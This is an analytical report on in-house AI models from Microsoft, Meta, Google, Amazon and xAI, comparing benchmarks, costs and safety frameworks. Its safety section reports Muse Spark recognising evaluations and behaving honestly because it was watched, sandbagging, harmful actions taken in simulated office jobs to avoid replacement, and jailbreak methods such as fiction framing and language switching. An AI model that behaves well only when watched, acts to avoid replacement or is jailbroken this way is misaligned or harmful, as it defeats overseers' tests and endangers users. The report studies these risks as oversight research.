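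Few of these objections apply when a company distils its own model. In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-weights model with 30 billion parameters distilled from its larger Muse model, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Meta owns both models, so the smaller one's origin is no harder to trace than the larger one's.

### MAI-Base-2 and OpenAI's base model

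MAI-Base-2, which Microsoft announced in October 2026, has 80 billion active parameters, 2.3 times as many as MAI-Base-1, and nearly three times as many parameters in total. Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2* reports that pre-training took 38 days on 16,000 GB200s. At the same 40% utilisation, that would be about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, seven or eight times the compute used for MAI-Base-1. It would also imply about 110 trillion training tokens, which is remarkably many, so utilisation may well have been below 40%.

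Suleyman told employees that Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 had beaten the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6, with a quarter of the training compute. 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026) relays the account from Business Insider. Microsoft had compared the two models privately, using technical information it holds about OpenAI's models, on tests of how well each predicts patterns in data. Suleyman's claim amounts to an efficiency gain of more than four over OpenAI.

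Five weeks later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their base models by *log-perplexity*, another name for the loss described above, and use it for shared safety standards. Suleyman replied the same day. Microsoft had run its models on OpenAI's test set with OpenAI's permission. The table gives the results alongside OpenAI's figures, all as reported by Faisal (2026) in *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard*. The last column converts each figure into the typical probability that the model gave to the right token, assuming natural logarithms, as is usual.

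| Base model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| MAI-Base-1 | 0.878 | 42% |
| MAI-Base-2 | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI model behind recent mathematical breakthroughs | about 0.76 | 47% |

The shared tokenizer turned out to be useful here. A model that cuts text into longer tokens has a harder guess to make each time, so losses from different tokenizers don't match up. Microsoft's and OpenAI's recent models use the same one. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used an older tokenizer, and their figures may need correcting.)

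In public, Suleyman was more modest, saying that MAI-Base-2 was "in the same ballpark" as the base of GPT-5.6 Sol. Both statements can be true, because Microsoft's own tests give half their weight to coding, and a model could win on those but only come close on a set that OpenAI assembled. Still, an executive whose model had clearly won on a rival's test would normally say so. The public result supports the view that Microsoft has roughly caught up with that model, but the claim to have beaten it rests on tests that nobody outside Microsoft has seen.

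Matching that model would also not mean matching OpenAI. According to mtslive, in *The Sol Also Rises*, the model's pre-training reportedly finished in March 2026, seven months before Microsoft's announcement. The newsletter also argues that OpenAI had to keep the model small enough to run on very fast inference chips. By November, OpenAI had newer models below 0.8.

The quarter of the compute is harder to assess. Microsoft is one of the few companies that could know what OpenAI spent, but it hasn't published either total, and the ratio may leave out experiments and failed runs. The later start helps as well. If the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every year, then seven months of progress across the whole field would cut it by a third before Microsoft contributed anything of its own. (Suleyman also said that the model needed only a twelfth of the compute of a DeepSeek model, without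 naming which one.)

Much of the recent progress in frontier models appears to have come after pre-training. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score almost the same on OpenAI's chart, although GPT-5.2 came nearly three years later and is vastly more useful. The blogger thezvi (2026) concludes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's progress between the two came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Ivanov reaches a similar result in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, using models that anyone can download. He compared reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity and found that their scores on an index of many benchmarks still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models. The margin of error runs from 35% to 75%, so even the low end leaves about a third of the progress outside pre-training, though closed models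 may behave differently.

A good base model is therefore a promising start for Microsoft, but the company still has to turn it into a finished model. When Microsoft AI released its November batch of coding, security and media models, its website still offered MAI-Thinking-1, built on the older base model, for general reasoning. The comparison that matters to customers will come when Microsoft releases a version of MAI-Base-2 that has been fully trained with reinforcement learning.

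### From Muse Spark to Muse Wonder

Meta instead released models as it progressed. The first, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026. It accepted text, speech and images but produced only text, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026). Meta kept the model's weights private, unlike the open weights of its earlier Llama models.

Muse Spark did well on some health and image tests and poorly on coding and agent work. *Life After Llama* reports that Meta presented it mainly as proof that its redesigned architecture worked. That is a fair use of a small model and close to how Microsoft uses its ladder, except that Meta released this model to the public. Clauday's *Meta Muse Spark* reports that Meta also said pre-training had taken less than a tenth of the compute of Llama 4 Maverick. If the new model was at least as capable, the efficiency gain was more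 than tenfold. That figure depends heavily on the baseline, though. Maverick's failure had made Meta start again, and it is easier to improve a lot on a bad design than a little on a good one.

Meta released an improved version, Muse Spark 1.1, in July. Weiss (2026) reported in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* that Meta promoted its reasoning, video captioning and coding, which had been the weak point of the first release. Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which Meta trained at its Prometheus site, followed in October. Meta calls them the next step on its scaling ladder and says the rebuilding began fourteen months earlier. It first replaced its training software and methods, then tried them on a small model, and only then paid for large base models. This order was sensible for a company that had just wasted a great deal of compute on Llama 4, because Meta would have found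 out before using much compute if the new methods had failed.

Meta describes its training in much less detail than Microsoft, but it has published one result that bears on whether large base models are worth their cost. As the first section described, Muse Wonder Full did better on unfamiliar tasks than Muse Spark 1.3's results would predict. Meta tested both models at several levels of reasoning effort. More reasoning helped both by similar amounts on unfamiliar tasks, so it didn't close the gap.

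This suggests that a company can't make up for a small base model just by letting it think longer. Meta plausibly credits the larger base, but the two models also differ in other ways. Meta trained Muse Wonder on a varied set of long-running tasks, and that training could help with unfamiliar work whatever the size of the base. Meta also decided which tasks counted as unfamiliar. Giving a small and a large base model the same post-training would show whether the size of the base explains the difference, and Meta has the models and chips to do it.

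## Testing the model against rivals and putting it into products

A base model's loss measures how well it predicts text, but customers use finished models and compare them with the alternatives. To judge an in-house unit, an outsider needs to know how its models score on tests the company didn't choose and how much of the company's own business those models handle.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

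A single benchmark stops being useful once the best models answer nearly all of it. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI). For each benchmark it fits an S-shaped curve that relates a model's ability to its expected score. The usual form of such a curve is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (a − d)))

where a is the model's ability, d the benchmark's difficulty and s how steeply scores rise with ability. Epoch estimates these values together from all the scores it has. It then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, gets 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, gets 150.

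The table applies the formula to two invented benchmarks, both with s = 0.2.

| Benchmark | Model with an ECI of 166 | Model with an ECI of 174 |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty 150 | 96% | 99% |
| Difficulty 170 | 31% | 69% |

The two models score almost the same on the easier benchmark, but the stronger model scores more than twice as high on the harder one. A company can therefore make its model look close to the leader by reporting older, easier tests.

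Epoch scores a model only if it has results on at least four benchmarks. Some results come from the developers, who may report only the flattering ones, so Epoch also runs tests itself and collects scores from independent leaderboards. It admits that it may still overrate a model whose developer has tuned it for popular benchmarks.

### Turning points into months

The best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set the record of 174 in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The other top model is OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Hong (2026) in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). That is 8 points behind Fable 5.2, or about seven months of progress at 14 points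 a year.

1. The gap is 174 − 166 = 8 points.
2. At 14 points a year, the frontier takes 8 / 14 = 0.57 years to rise that far.
3. That is 0.57 × 12 = 6.9 months.

Before Fable 5.2 came out, the best score was 169, so Argon was only 3 points, or 2.6 months, behind. Its lag more than doubled in a few weeks because Anthropic released an unusually strong model. Argon was less than two months behind Epoch AI's trend line, which stood at about 168 in mid-November. Epoch found that no model since GPT-4 has led the index for much longer than three months, so a company's average lag over several releases is a better guide than its lag on any one day.

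Scores also change when Epoch adds new results. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, which had risen to 169 by November. Those three points correspond to two and a half months of lag, so small differences in lag mean little.

The next table compares each company's most recent model in these Epoch figures with the best score at the time.

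| Company | Model | Score | Best score then | Gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | 166 | 169 | 3 | 2.6 months |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 (August 2026) | 156.2 | 162.5 | 6.3 | 5.4 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 (August 2026) | 155.2 | 162.5 | 7.3 | 6.3 months |
| Amazon | Nova Pro (December 2024) | 123.9 | 136.6 | 12.8 | 11 months |
| Microsoft | No MAI model as of 1 September 2026 | – | – | – | – |

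Another way to measure the lag is to find when a leading model first reached the same score. By that method, Muse Spark 1.2 was eight months behind and Grok 4.6 was six months behind, close to the figures in the table. Nova Pro does much worse, scoring slightly below the original GPT-4, which was 21 months older.

Google, Meta and xAI have all released newer models since. xAI's owner, Elon Musk, said in November 2026 that Grok 4.8, then unreleased, was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the International Business Times UK reported. Owners rarely understate their own products, so this is fairly good evidence that xAI was still behind. Opus 5.5 had shared the top of Epoch's index in October, but Fable 5.2 had overtaken it by the time Musk spoke.

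### Muse Wonder, Ergo and the MAI models

For Meta's current models, the best substitute is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently. In October, Muse Wonder Full scored 56, tying Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and trailing only Opus 5.5 at 58, while GPT-6 Astra scored 53 (Chen, 2026, *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*). A month later, Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Neon, scored 61 and ranked third behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 (Artificial Analysis, 2026, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*).

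This index has no yearly trend comparable to Epoch's 14 points, but it still allows a rough estimate of Meta's lag. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that in September the strongest version of Muse Spark 1.3 scored 62, the same as Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 had come out on 9 June, so Meta was about three months behind. The better score may partly reflect a different choice of tests, but it fits with Meta catching up during 2026.

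Scores on this index are comparable only if they come from the same date. The September score of 62 for Muse Spark 1.3 has since fallen to 37, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3*. The score fell because Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the index two days after announcing the 62. It replaced a science test that had become too easy and gave more weight to private test sets, whose questions developers can't train on.

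Muse Wonder also did well compared with some rivals on *DAYJOB*, Surge AI's test of tax work, where an attempt must meet 95% of the grading criteria to pass. It passed on 6% of its attempts, against 4.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 3.2% for Gemini 4 Argon. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 10.8%.

Amazon's Ergo and Microsoft's newest models are harder to compare with rivals. Ergo is only days old, and the evidence for it so far comes from Amazon's own test. TrustList, a software directory, reports in *MAI Code 2* that it looked for an independent test of Microsoft's November coding model of that name and found none. Outsiders can at least check whether Microsoft meets its goal of trailing each leading model by only three to six months. To meet it for Fable 5.2, Microsoft would need a model scoring about 174 between February and May 2027.

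### The comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.6

When Microsoft released MAI-Thinking-1 in June 2026, it reported that people preferred the model to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Professional raters from Surge, a Microsoft partner, compared the two models' answers on 1,276 varied tasks, including some multi-turn conversations, without knowing which model wrote which answer. The design is respectable, and there are enough tasks to detect a small preference, but the text of Microsoft AI's announcement doesn't give the margin. If each task produced one vote and there were no ties, a split of 53% to 47% would be statistically significant.

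The choice of rival matters more. Several stronger models were already on sale, as Epoch's scores show.

| Model | Released in 2026 | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 February | 152.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February | 155.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 157.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 158.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 161.7 |

The comparison with Sonnet 4.6 doesn't show that MAI-Thinking-1 had reached the frontier. If the two were about equally capable, MAI-Thinking-1 was 9.5 points, or eight months, behind GPT-5.5 Pro. Microsoft can reply that it built a medium-sized model and compared it with another company's mid-range one, which is a reasonable comparison for a customer on a budget.

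Preference votes also measure only part of a model's ability. Raters can tell whether an answer is clear and follows instructions, but they may miss an error in a long calculation. Developers can also tune a model to win votes, as Meta did with a special version of Llama 4 for a voting site.

Microsoft separately claimed that MAI-Thinking-1 was level with Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks that software grades automatically. Wheatley (2026), in *Microsoft is reportedly ditching OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models*, mixed up the two claims, writing that the model had matched Opus 4.6 at coding in blind tests. Microsoft took the rivals' scores in its results table from their own documentation, so the models may have worked with different tools or time limits.

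A model's settings can change a result as much as the choice of rival. Gemini 4 Neon can reason at several levels of effort. On one document-reading test it scored 33.4% at high effort and 28.0% at extra-high effort, although extra-high gave it the best overall score. If a company reported the better setting for each test, customers could match those results only if they knew in advance which setting to use.

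Repeated attempts help even more. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time has a 94% chance (1 − 0.7⁸) of solving it at least once in eight attempts. That is useful if software can pick out the right answer, as it often can in programming, but in most office work somebody has to read all eight.

A high score on independent tests doesn't guarantee good work. Hong tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

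### Routing between two models

A company can use its own model in products before the model reaches the frontier. In *routing*, software estimates how hard each request is and sends easy ones to a cheap in-house model and hard ones to a partner's stronger model. Another version tries the cheap model first and calls the stronger one only if the answer fails a check. This works well for code, which software can test, but a failed first attempt adds delay and expense.

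Microsoft's test results give a sense of the savings. A coding task cost $0.309 on average with MAI Code 2, $0.761 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $6.306 with Claude Opus 5.5, according to 吴 (2026), in *微软编程 AI 模型*. Suppose that a product sends 80% of its tasks to MAI Code 2 and the rest to Opus 5.5, and that these costs hold for both groups. The average cost is

0.8 × $0.309 + 0.2 × $6.306 = $1.51,

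which is 76% less than using Opus 5.5 for everything. However, $1.26 of the $1.51 goes to Anthropic. The in-house model handles four tasks in five, and the partner still gets 84% of the money.

In practice, hard tasks also use more tokens than easy ones, so the partner's share would probably be higher. Routers sometimes send difficult requests to the weaker model by mistake, and the user then gets a poor answer without knowing that a better one was available.

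### Which models the companies use

By July 2026, Microsoft had begun replacing OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in some app features with its own models where those were cheaper or where customers' data had to stay in a particular region. A source told Bloomberg that the change covered tens of thousands of prompts in apps such as Excel and Outlook. Wheatley points out that Copilot handles many millions of prompts a week. If the numbers were 50,000 and 10 million, for example, Microsoft would have moved 0.5% of the prompts.

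OpenAI and Anthropic models still handled most of Copilot's traffic, according to *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft had made more progress using its own models for narrower tasks. It was testing its transcription model across Teams and Copilot and introducing an image model in Bing and PowerPoint.

In November, Microsoft's GitHub (2026) added MAI Code 2 and the smaller MAI Code 2 Flash to its Copilot coding assistant. Copilot users choose a model from a menu, so how often they choose Microsoft's models will be better evidence of demand than how often Microsoft's router selects them. Another version, MAI Work Flash, now serves Microsoft 365 products, according to TrustList's *MAI Code 2 Flash*. Microsoft may therefore have moved many more prompts to its own models since July.

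Google is furthest along. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* that Gemini 4 Neon replaced Argon in the Gemini app in November. Neon costs developers $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, a quarter less than Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google had released only weeks earlier. As a coding agent, Neon scored 59 in Artificial Analysis' tests, about the same as Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, but it cost $6.86 per task, compared with $12.61 for Opus and $15.47 for Fable. Google can therefore use its own model for some of the most demanding work it sells.

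Meta launched Muse Wonder through its developer interface and its coding product, Muse Code. Muse Wonder Full was available only to Muse Code subscribers. Meta said that Muse Wonder would soon reach the Muse app, starting with paying users, and that it would use the model to develop specialised ones for everybody else. Meta's assistant therefore runs on Meta's own models, but most of its users won't get the best one, probably because of cost. Chen reported that developers pay $4 per million input tokens for Muse Wonder, compared with $1.25 for July's Muse Spark 1.1, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Developers can easily switch to a competitor, so their spending is a harder test of Meta's models than use inside Meta's own apps.

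When Amazon relaunched its Alexa assistant as Alexa+ in February 2025, it used both its own Nova models and Anthropic's Claude, with software choosing between them for each request. Its shopping assistant, Rufus, has also used both, along with a model Amazon trained for shopping. The mix may well have changed since Amazon shelved most of the Nova models.

### Measuring self-sufficiency

A company that says it is becoming self-sufficient usually cites the number of requests its own models handle. The company can easily raise that number, for instance by adding a feature that suggests a title for every document, so a board should ask for two more figures.

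One measure of a company's independence from its partner's model is the share of revenue from products whose customers would stay if that model disappeared. A coding assistant may send most of its requests to an in-house model and still lose most of its subscribers without the partner's model, because they pay for that model's help with difficult problems.

The other measure is the share of the hardest tasks that the in-house model can do. To estimate it, the company could take a random sample of the requests that its router now sends to the partner, run them through both models, and have experts grade the results without knowing which model produced them. It should repeat this every few months with new requests, because customers will ask for harder things as agents improve.

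Measured by the number of requests, Microsoft had barely started moving to its own models in July, and it could progress rapidly on that measure without becoming much less dependent on OpenAI and Anthropic. According to TrustList, Microsoft says it hasn't yet tuned MAI Code 2 for scientific research or very long-running agents. Customers are likely to want the strongest model available for those jobs.

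### Whether slightly behind is good enough

Microsoft argued in November that most companies don't need the best model for every coding job (Smith, 2026, *At Ignite, Microsoft Makes the Case for “Good Enough” Coding Models*). According to Microsoft AI, MAI Code 2 reaches 96% of Opus 5.5's performance at 5% of the price, and 98% of GPT-6.1 Sol's performance at about 40% of the price. These figures are averages over four benchmarks, and TrustList notes that the costs include a 50% promotional discount.

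Whether this is a good deal depends on how much a failed task costs the customer. Suppose Opus 5.5 solves 70% of a company's tasks. MAI Code 2 would then solve 67.2% and GPT-6.1 Sol 68.6%, based on Microsoft's ratios. The last column shows the saving per task divided by the difference in success rates. If a failure costs the company more than this amount, the rival is the better buy.

| Rival | Price of MAI Code 2 | Saving per task | Break-even cost of a failure |
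|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Discounted | $6.00 | $214 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Full | $5.69 | $203 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Discounted | $0.45 | $33 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Full | $0.14 | $10 |

Microsoft's case for MAI Code 2 is strong for routine work in the headline comparison with Opus 5.5, because an engineer can often spot and fix a small error for much less than $200. The case is weak against GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model, especially once the discount ends, because $10 buys only a few minutes of an engineer's time.

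Cheap models from other developers also weaken the argument. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol came within one point of Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3, a Chinese model, came within three, both at little more than a third of its cost per task. A platform company that only needs a model slightly behind the frontier can buy one from several suppliers, so its own model has to be cheaper still or offer something those suppliers can't, such as control over where customers' data goes.

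The main objection to "good enough" is that customers will move to whichever agent works best, and that small differences between models grow large over a long job. Suppose one agent gets each step right 99% of the time and another 98%. If neither can correct its mistakes, the first will finish 37% of its 100-step jobs and the second 13%. Real agents notice and repair some errors, so the difference is usually smaller. But it will matter much more to companies that hand over whole projects than to those that ask for one function at a time.

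Both views can be right about different customers, and a router lets one product serve both groups. But the customers who want the best agent are likely to spend the most, and for now Microsoft depends on its partners to keep them. Once the promotional price ends, programmers' choices from GitHub's menu will give an early indication of whether they consider MAI Code 2 good enough at twice the price.

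## Making safety commitments and checking whether they are kept

Benchmarks like those in Epoch's index measure how useful a model is. A company also has to find out how dangerous it is, because a model that helps a biologist fix a failed experiment may also help someone else make a weapon. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI have each published a *safety framework*, a policy that names dangerous abilities, describes how the company will test for them and commits the company to act on the results. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve such policies, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

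### How a framework leads to a decision

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* took effect in April 2026, and Meta used it that month to assess Muse Spark's risks, including those from biological and chemical weapons.

1. Meta chose an outcome to prevent, such as people with little or moderate skill obtaining a known weapon.
2. It described a way this could happen, which it calls a threat scenario. In one, a small group uses the model to get through laboratory work that would otherwise defeat it.
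3. It listed the abilities the model would need and tested for them. For such tests Meta typically uses a version without safeguards, because a refusal would hide what the model knows.
4. It compared the results with a *capability threshold*, the level of ability at which the framework demands more protection. Meta rates the risk "high" if releasing the model could substantially contribute to any threat scenario.
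5. It added safeguards, tested them and judged how much risk was left. Meta may release the model only if that is "moderate or lower".

According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, the model did substantially better than human experts at some laboratory troubleshooting and scored 92% on tasks about carrying out an attack. Meta rated the risk high because it couldn't rule out that the model could contribute substantially to a threat scenario. This rule is cautious because doubt is enough to trigger the safeguards.

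Meta then trained the model to refuse such requests and set up monitoring of users who keep making them. Its assistant refused 98% of the prompts in one biological test, compared with 75% for GPT-5.4 and 59% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The comparison slightly favors Meta, because it tested its own finished product but used the rival models through their developer interfaces, without any extra protections their makers add in their apps.

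Even at 98%, a persistent user could still get an answer. If each request had an independent 2% chance of getting through, someone who made 50 requests would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of getting at least one answer. Real attempts aren't independent, and one answer is far from a weapon, but the calculation shows why Meta also watches for persistent users. It can't do that with an open-weights model, because users run it on their own computers, where they can also train away its refusals. A company that releases a model's weights, as Amazon did with Ergo, therefore has to be much surer that the model isn't dangerous before releasing it.

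Meta also postponed a full test of whether Muse Spark could help a well-funded group develop a new kind of biological weapon, because the model was at first available only in Meta's own products. The framework covers only harms that are plausible, catastrophic, impossible without general-purpose AI, and either immediate or irreparable. Other teams at Meta deal with damage that builds up slowly.

### The frameworks compared

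The table shows the frameworks of seven companies in the versions dated in the first column. "Weapons" means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Company and version | Risks covered | Loss of human control | At a threshold | Outside testing | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment | Yes | Google reviews the case for safety before release | Optional | Large-scale use covered |
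| Meta, April 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Yes | Release only once safeguards have reduced the risk | "Where appropriate" | Regular assessments |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy | Partly, through autonomy | Reduce the risk or pause | "As appropriate" | Pause rule covers development |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research | Not separately | No release without sufficient safeguards | Optional | Rules centre on release |
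| xAI, August 2025 | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Yes | Model must stay within benchmark limits | Optional | May disclose some figures |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Yes | Safeguards and published risk reports, with no automatic pause | Review of some reports | Covered |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Partly, through self-improvement | Safeguards before release, and during development at the top level | If OpenAI thinks it warranted | Significant agents covered |

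Internal use matters because a lab's strongest model may work on the lab's own code for months before any customer sees it. A framework that applies only at release would not cover those months. The risk of people losing control of a model depends little on whether the model is used inside the company or outside it.

Recent revisions have strengthened some safety frameworks and weakened others. Google added manipulation and misalignment to the risks its framework covers, and extended some of its rules to internal use. Meta's earlier framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* that it was adding loss of control and would publish a safety report with its releases.

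But Meta also softened its language. The old framework required Meta to stop development at the highest risk level, "critical". The new one labels that level "Develop with Mitigations" and allows work to continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". Meta must protect a critical model against theft only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". It attaches no such condition to the level below, so its written commitment to prevent theft is weaker for the more dangerous model.

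Anthropic loosened its policy more openly. Since 2023 it had promised to pause if its models' abilities got ahead of its safeguards. In February 2026 it made that promise much more conditional and committed to regular public risk reports instead. It argued that a developer that stops alone may leave the field to less careful ones. OpenAI had already reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

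xAI's framework has the merit of containing numbers. One limit uses MASK, a test that puts a model under pressure to contradict what it states when there is no pressure. xAI will not deploy a model that does so half the time or more. That is easy to check and very lenient. Grok 4.1 passed in November 2025 with a rate of 49%, worse than the 43% of Grok 4. When Meta ran MASK on other companies' models, it found an honesty rate of 90% for GPT-5.4 and 83% for Claude Opus 4.6, but only 44% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which would have failed xAI's test if the two companies ran it the same way.

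None of the seven frameworks requires a company to have outsiders test every frontier model, but Meta did invite outside testers. The security firm Irregular tested Muse Spark on multi-step attacks and describes the work in *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Meta's report gives a success rate of zero on that test.

### Muse Spark's awareness of being tested

Safety frameworks depend on tests, and tests are only useful if a model behaves the same way in them as in normal use. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes how frontier models can often tell tests from normal use, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*.

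Meta asked Apollo Research, a firm that looks for deception in AI models, to examine Muse Spark before its release. Apollo tested for sabotage, hidden actions, attempts by the model to copy itself elsewhere, and *sandbagging* (deliberately doing badly on a test). Apollo reports in *Scheming research* that Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed. In its written reasoning, the model often identified a scenario as an "alignment trap" and concluded that it should be honest because somebody was evaluating it.

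A little arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share b of the situations it takes to be real, never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and recognises a share a of tests. The tests will then show misbehaviour at a rate of

b × (1 − a).

If b is 10% and the model recognises 20% of the tests, the measured rate is 8%, which is close to the true rate. If it recognises 90% of the tests, the measured rate is 1%, and the developer badly underestimates the problem.

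In Meta's own tests, Muse Spark's reasoning mentioned a possible evaluation in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks, but in only 2.0% of samples from Meta's internal ones. This gap is consistent with the model having seen public tests, or discussions of them, in its training data. The model could have suspected a test in more samples than these figures show, since it may recognise a test without mentioning it. Meta then checked 20 evaluations for signs that this awareness had changed the model's behaviour and found them in three. None of the three measured dangerous capabilities or affected the decision to launch, and Meta released the model.

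Meta's decision was reasonable for biological weapons. Sandbagging would have made Muse Spark look less dangerous than it was, but Meta had already rated that risk high and built the safeguards. The decision is harder to defend for cyberattacks and loss of control, which Meta rated "moderate or lower", because an underestimate there could have meant missing safeguards. Meta had some evidence against an underestimate, since the model hardly ever mentioned being tested during the dangerous-capability evaluations and Meta found too little sign of sandbagging to worry about. But Meta also admits that a sufficiently strategic model could adjust its answers to make the whole set of results look credible, and that tests of behaviour alone can't rule this out.

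Other research suggests the problem may be more serious than three cases in twenty would imply. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), by Apollo's chief executive, reports that awareness of being tested rose from 1–2% in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in an experimental model trained with reinforcement learning. Covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers suppressed this awareness and fell when they strengthened it. In those experiments, at least, the model behaved well partly because it recognised the test.

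Muse Spark also did poorly in simulated office jobs designed to tempt a model into harmful acts, for example to avoid being replaced. It took such an action 47.7% of the time, compared with 51.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0% for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Meta could set this result aside at launch because, as it pointed out, its assistant wasn't yet working as an agent. Six months later Meta was selling Muse Wonder for agents that handle people's messages, calendars and private documents, so the same test now matters a great deal.

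### Suleyman's case for limited systems

Microsoft responded to such risks by promising a different kind of system. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) starts from the premise that if a superintelligence keeps improving itself, every company and government would have to contain and align it "constantly, in perpetuity". He writes that nobody he had met, including safety researchers, had a reassuring account of how to do this.

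He therefore proposed building something easier to control. Microsoft's systems would tackle particular problems, tend to specialise in a single field and have "real restrictions on autonomy". For example, a medical system that can only read a patient's records and suggest the next test cannot move money or copy itself to another computer, however good its diagnoses are.

In an interview for Albergotti (2025), *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, Suleyman said that keeping people in control would require giving up some capability. In his essay, he also conceded that less safe systems might develop faster and operate more freely. He called this a collective action problem that companies and governments would have to solve together, which leaves open what Microsoft will do if they don't.

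Albergotti thinks the concern is sincere but notes that it suits Microsoft's business. Companies that buy Office would be happy with average intelligence if it were extremely reliable, and a system that does unexpected things is hard to sell to them. This makes the promise more believable for everyday errors. It's weaker support for precautions against rare disasters, which customers can't see and may not want to pay for. (Albergotti also quotes the opposite view, from a venture capital firm's manifesto, that slowing AI down costs lives.)

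The argument is flawed because a system built for a narrow use can still have broad abilities. Suleyman's main example is MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that solved 85% of a medical journal's difficult cases, while doctors solved about 20%. But MAI-DxO is a layer of software that directs other models, and Microsoft got its best result with OpenAI's o3, a general reasoning model. The limits were in the software around o3. Such limits can work well, but the company, a customer or a thief can remove them far more easily than they could add new abilities to a truly narrow model. One of the three uses Suleyman hoped for, an AI companion for everyone, would itself need broad abilities.

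### What Microsoft then built

Seven months after the essay, Microsoft released MAI-Thinking-1, a general reasoning model trained partly to work as a coding agent. Coding agents read files, run commands and change programs with little supervision, so autonomy is much of what customers pay for. At the launch, Suleyman still described humanist superintelligence as the goal, according to TechRadar.

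The model doesn't fully disprove the argument, because it was well behind the leading models and Microsoft can limit what an agent may do inside each product. Microsoft is also building a healthcare model with the Mayo Clinic that is close to what Suleyman described. But Suleyman had also said that Microsoft was pursuing recursive self-improvement, which his essay gives as the reason a superintelligence is so hard to contain.

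To test MAI-Thinking-1 for safety, Microsoft AI's testers ran more than 2,170 scenarios of five to ten turns each, covering 25 policy areas, and tried to talk the model into breaking its rules. Common methods included presenting a request as fiction, claiming a professional qualification and escalating slowly from an innocent start. Microsoft's separate red team and outside firms did further tests. They found that the model would answer some requests in Yoruba, Telugu or Khmer that it refused in English, and Microsoft added training data to narrow the gap.

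The results for *jailbreaks*, attempts to get round a model's refusals, were about as good as those of its rivals.

| Type of attack | MAI-Thinking-1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple change to the request | 4.4% | 5.7% | 3.0% | 7.0% |
| Several changes combined | 17.6% | 15.0% | 17.4% | 13.9% |
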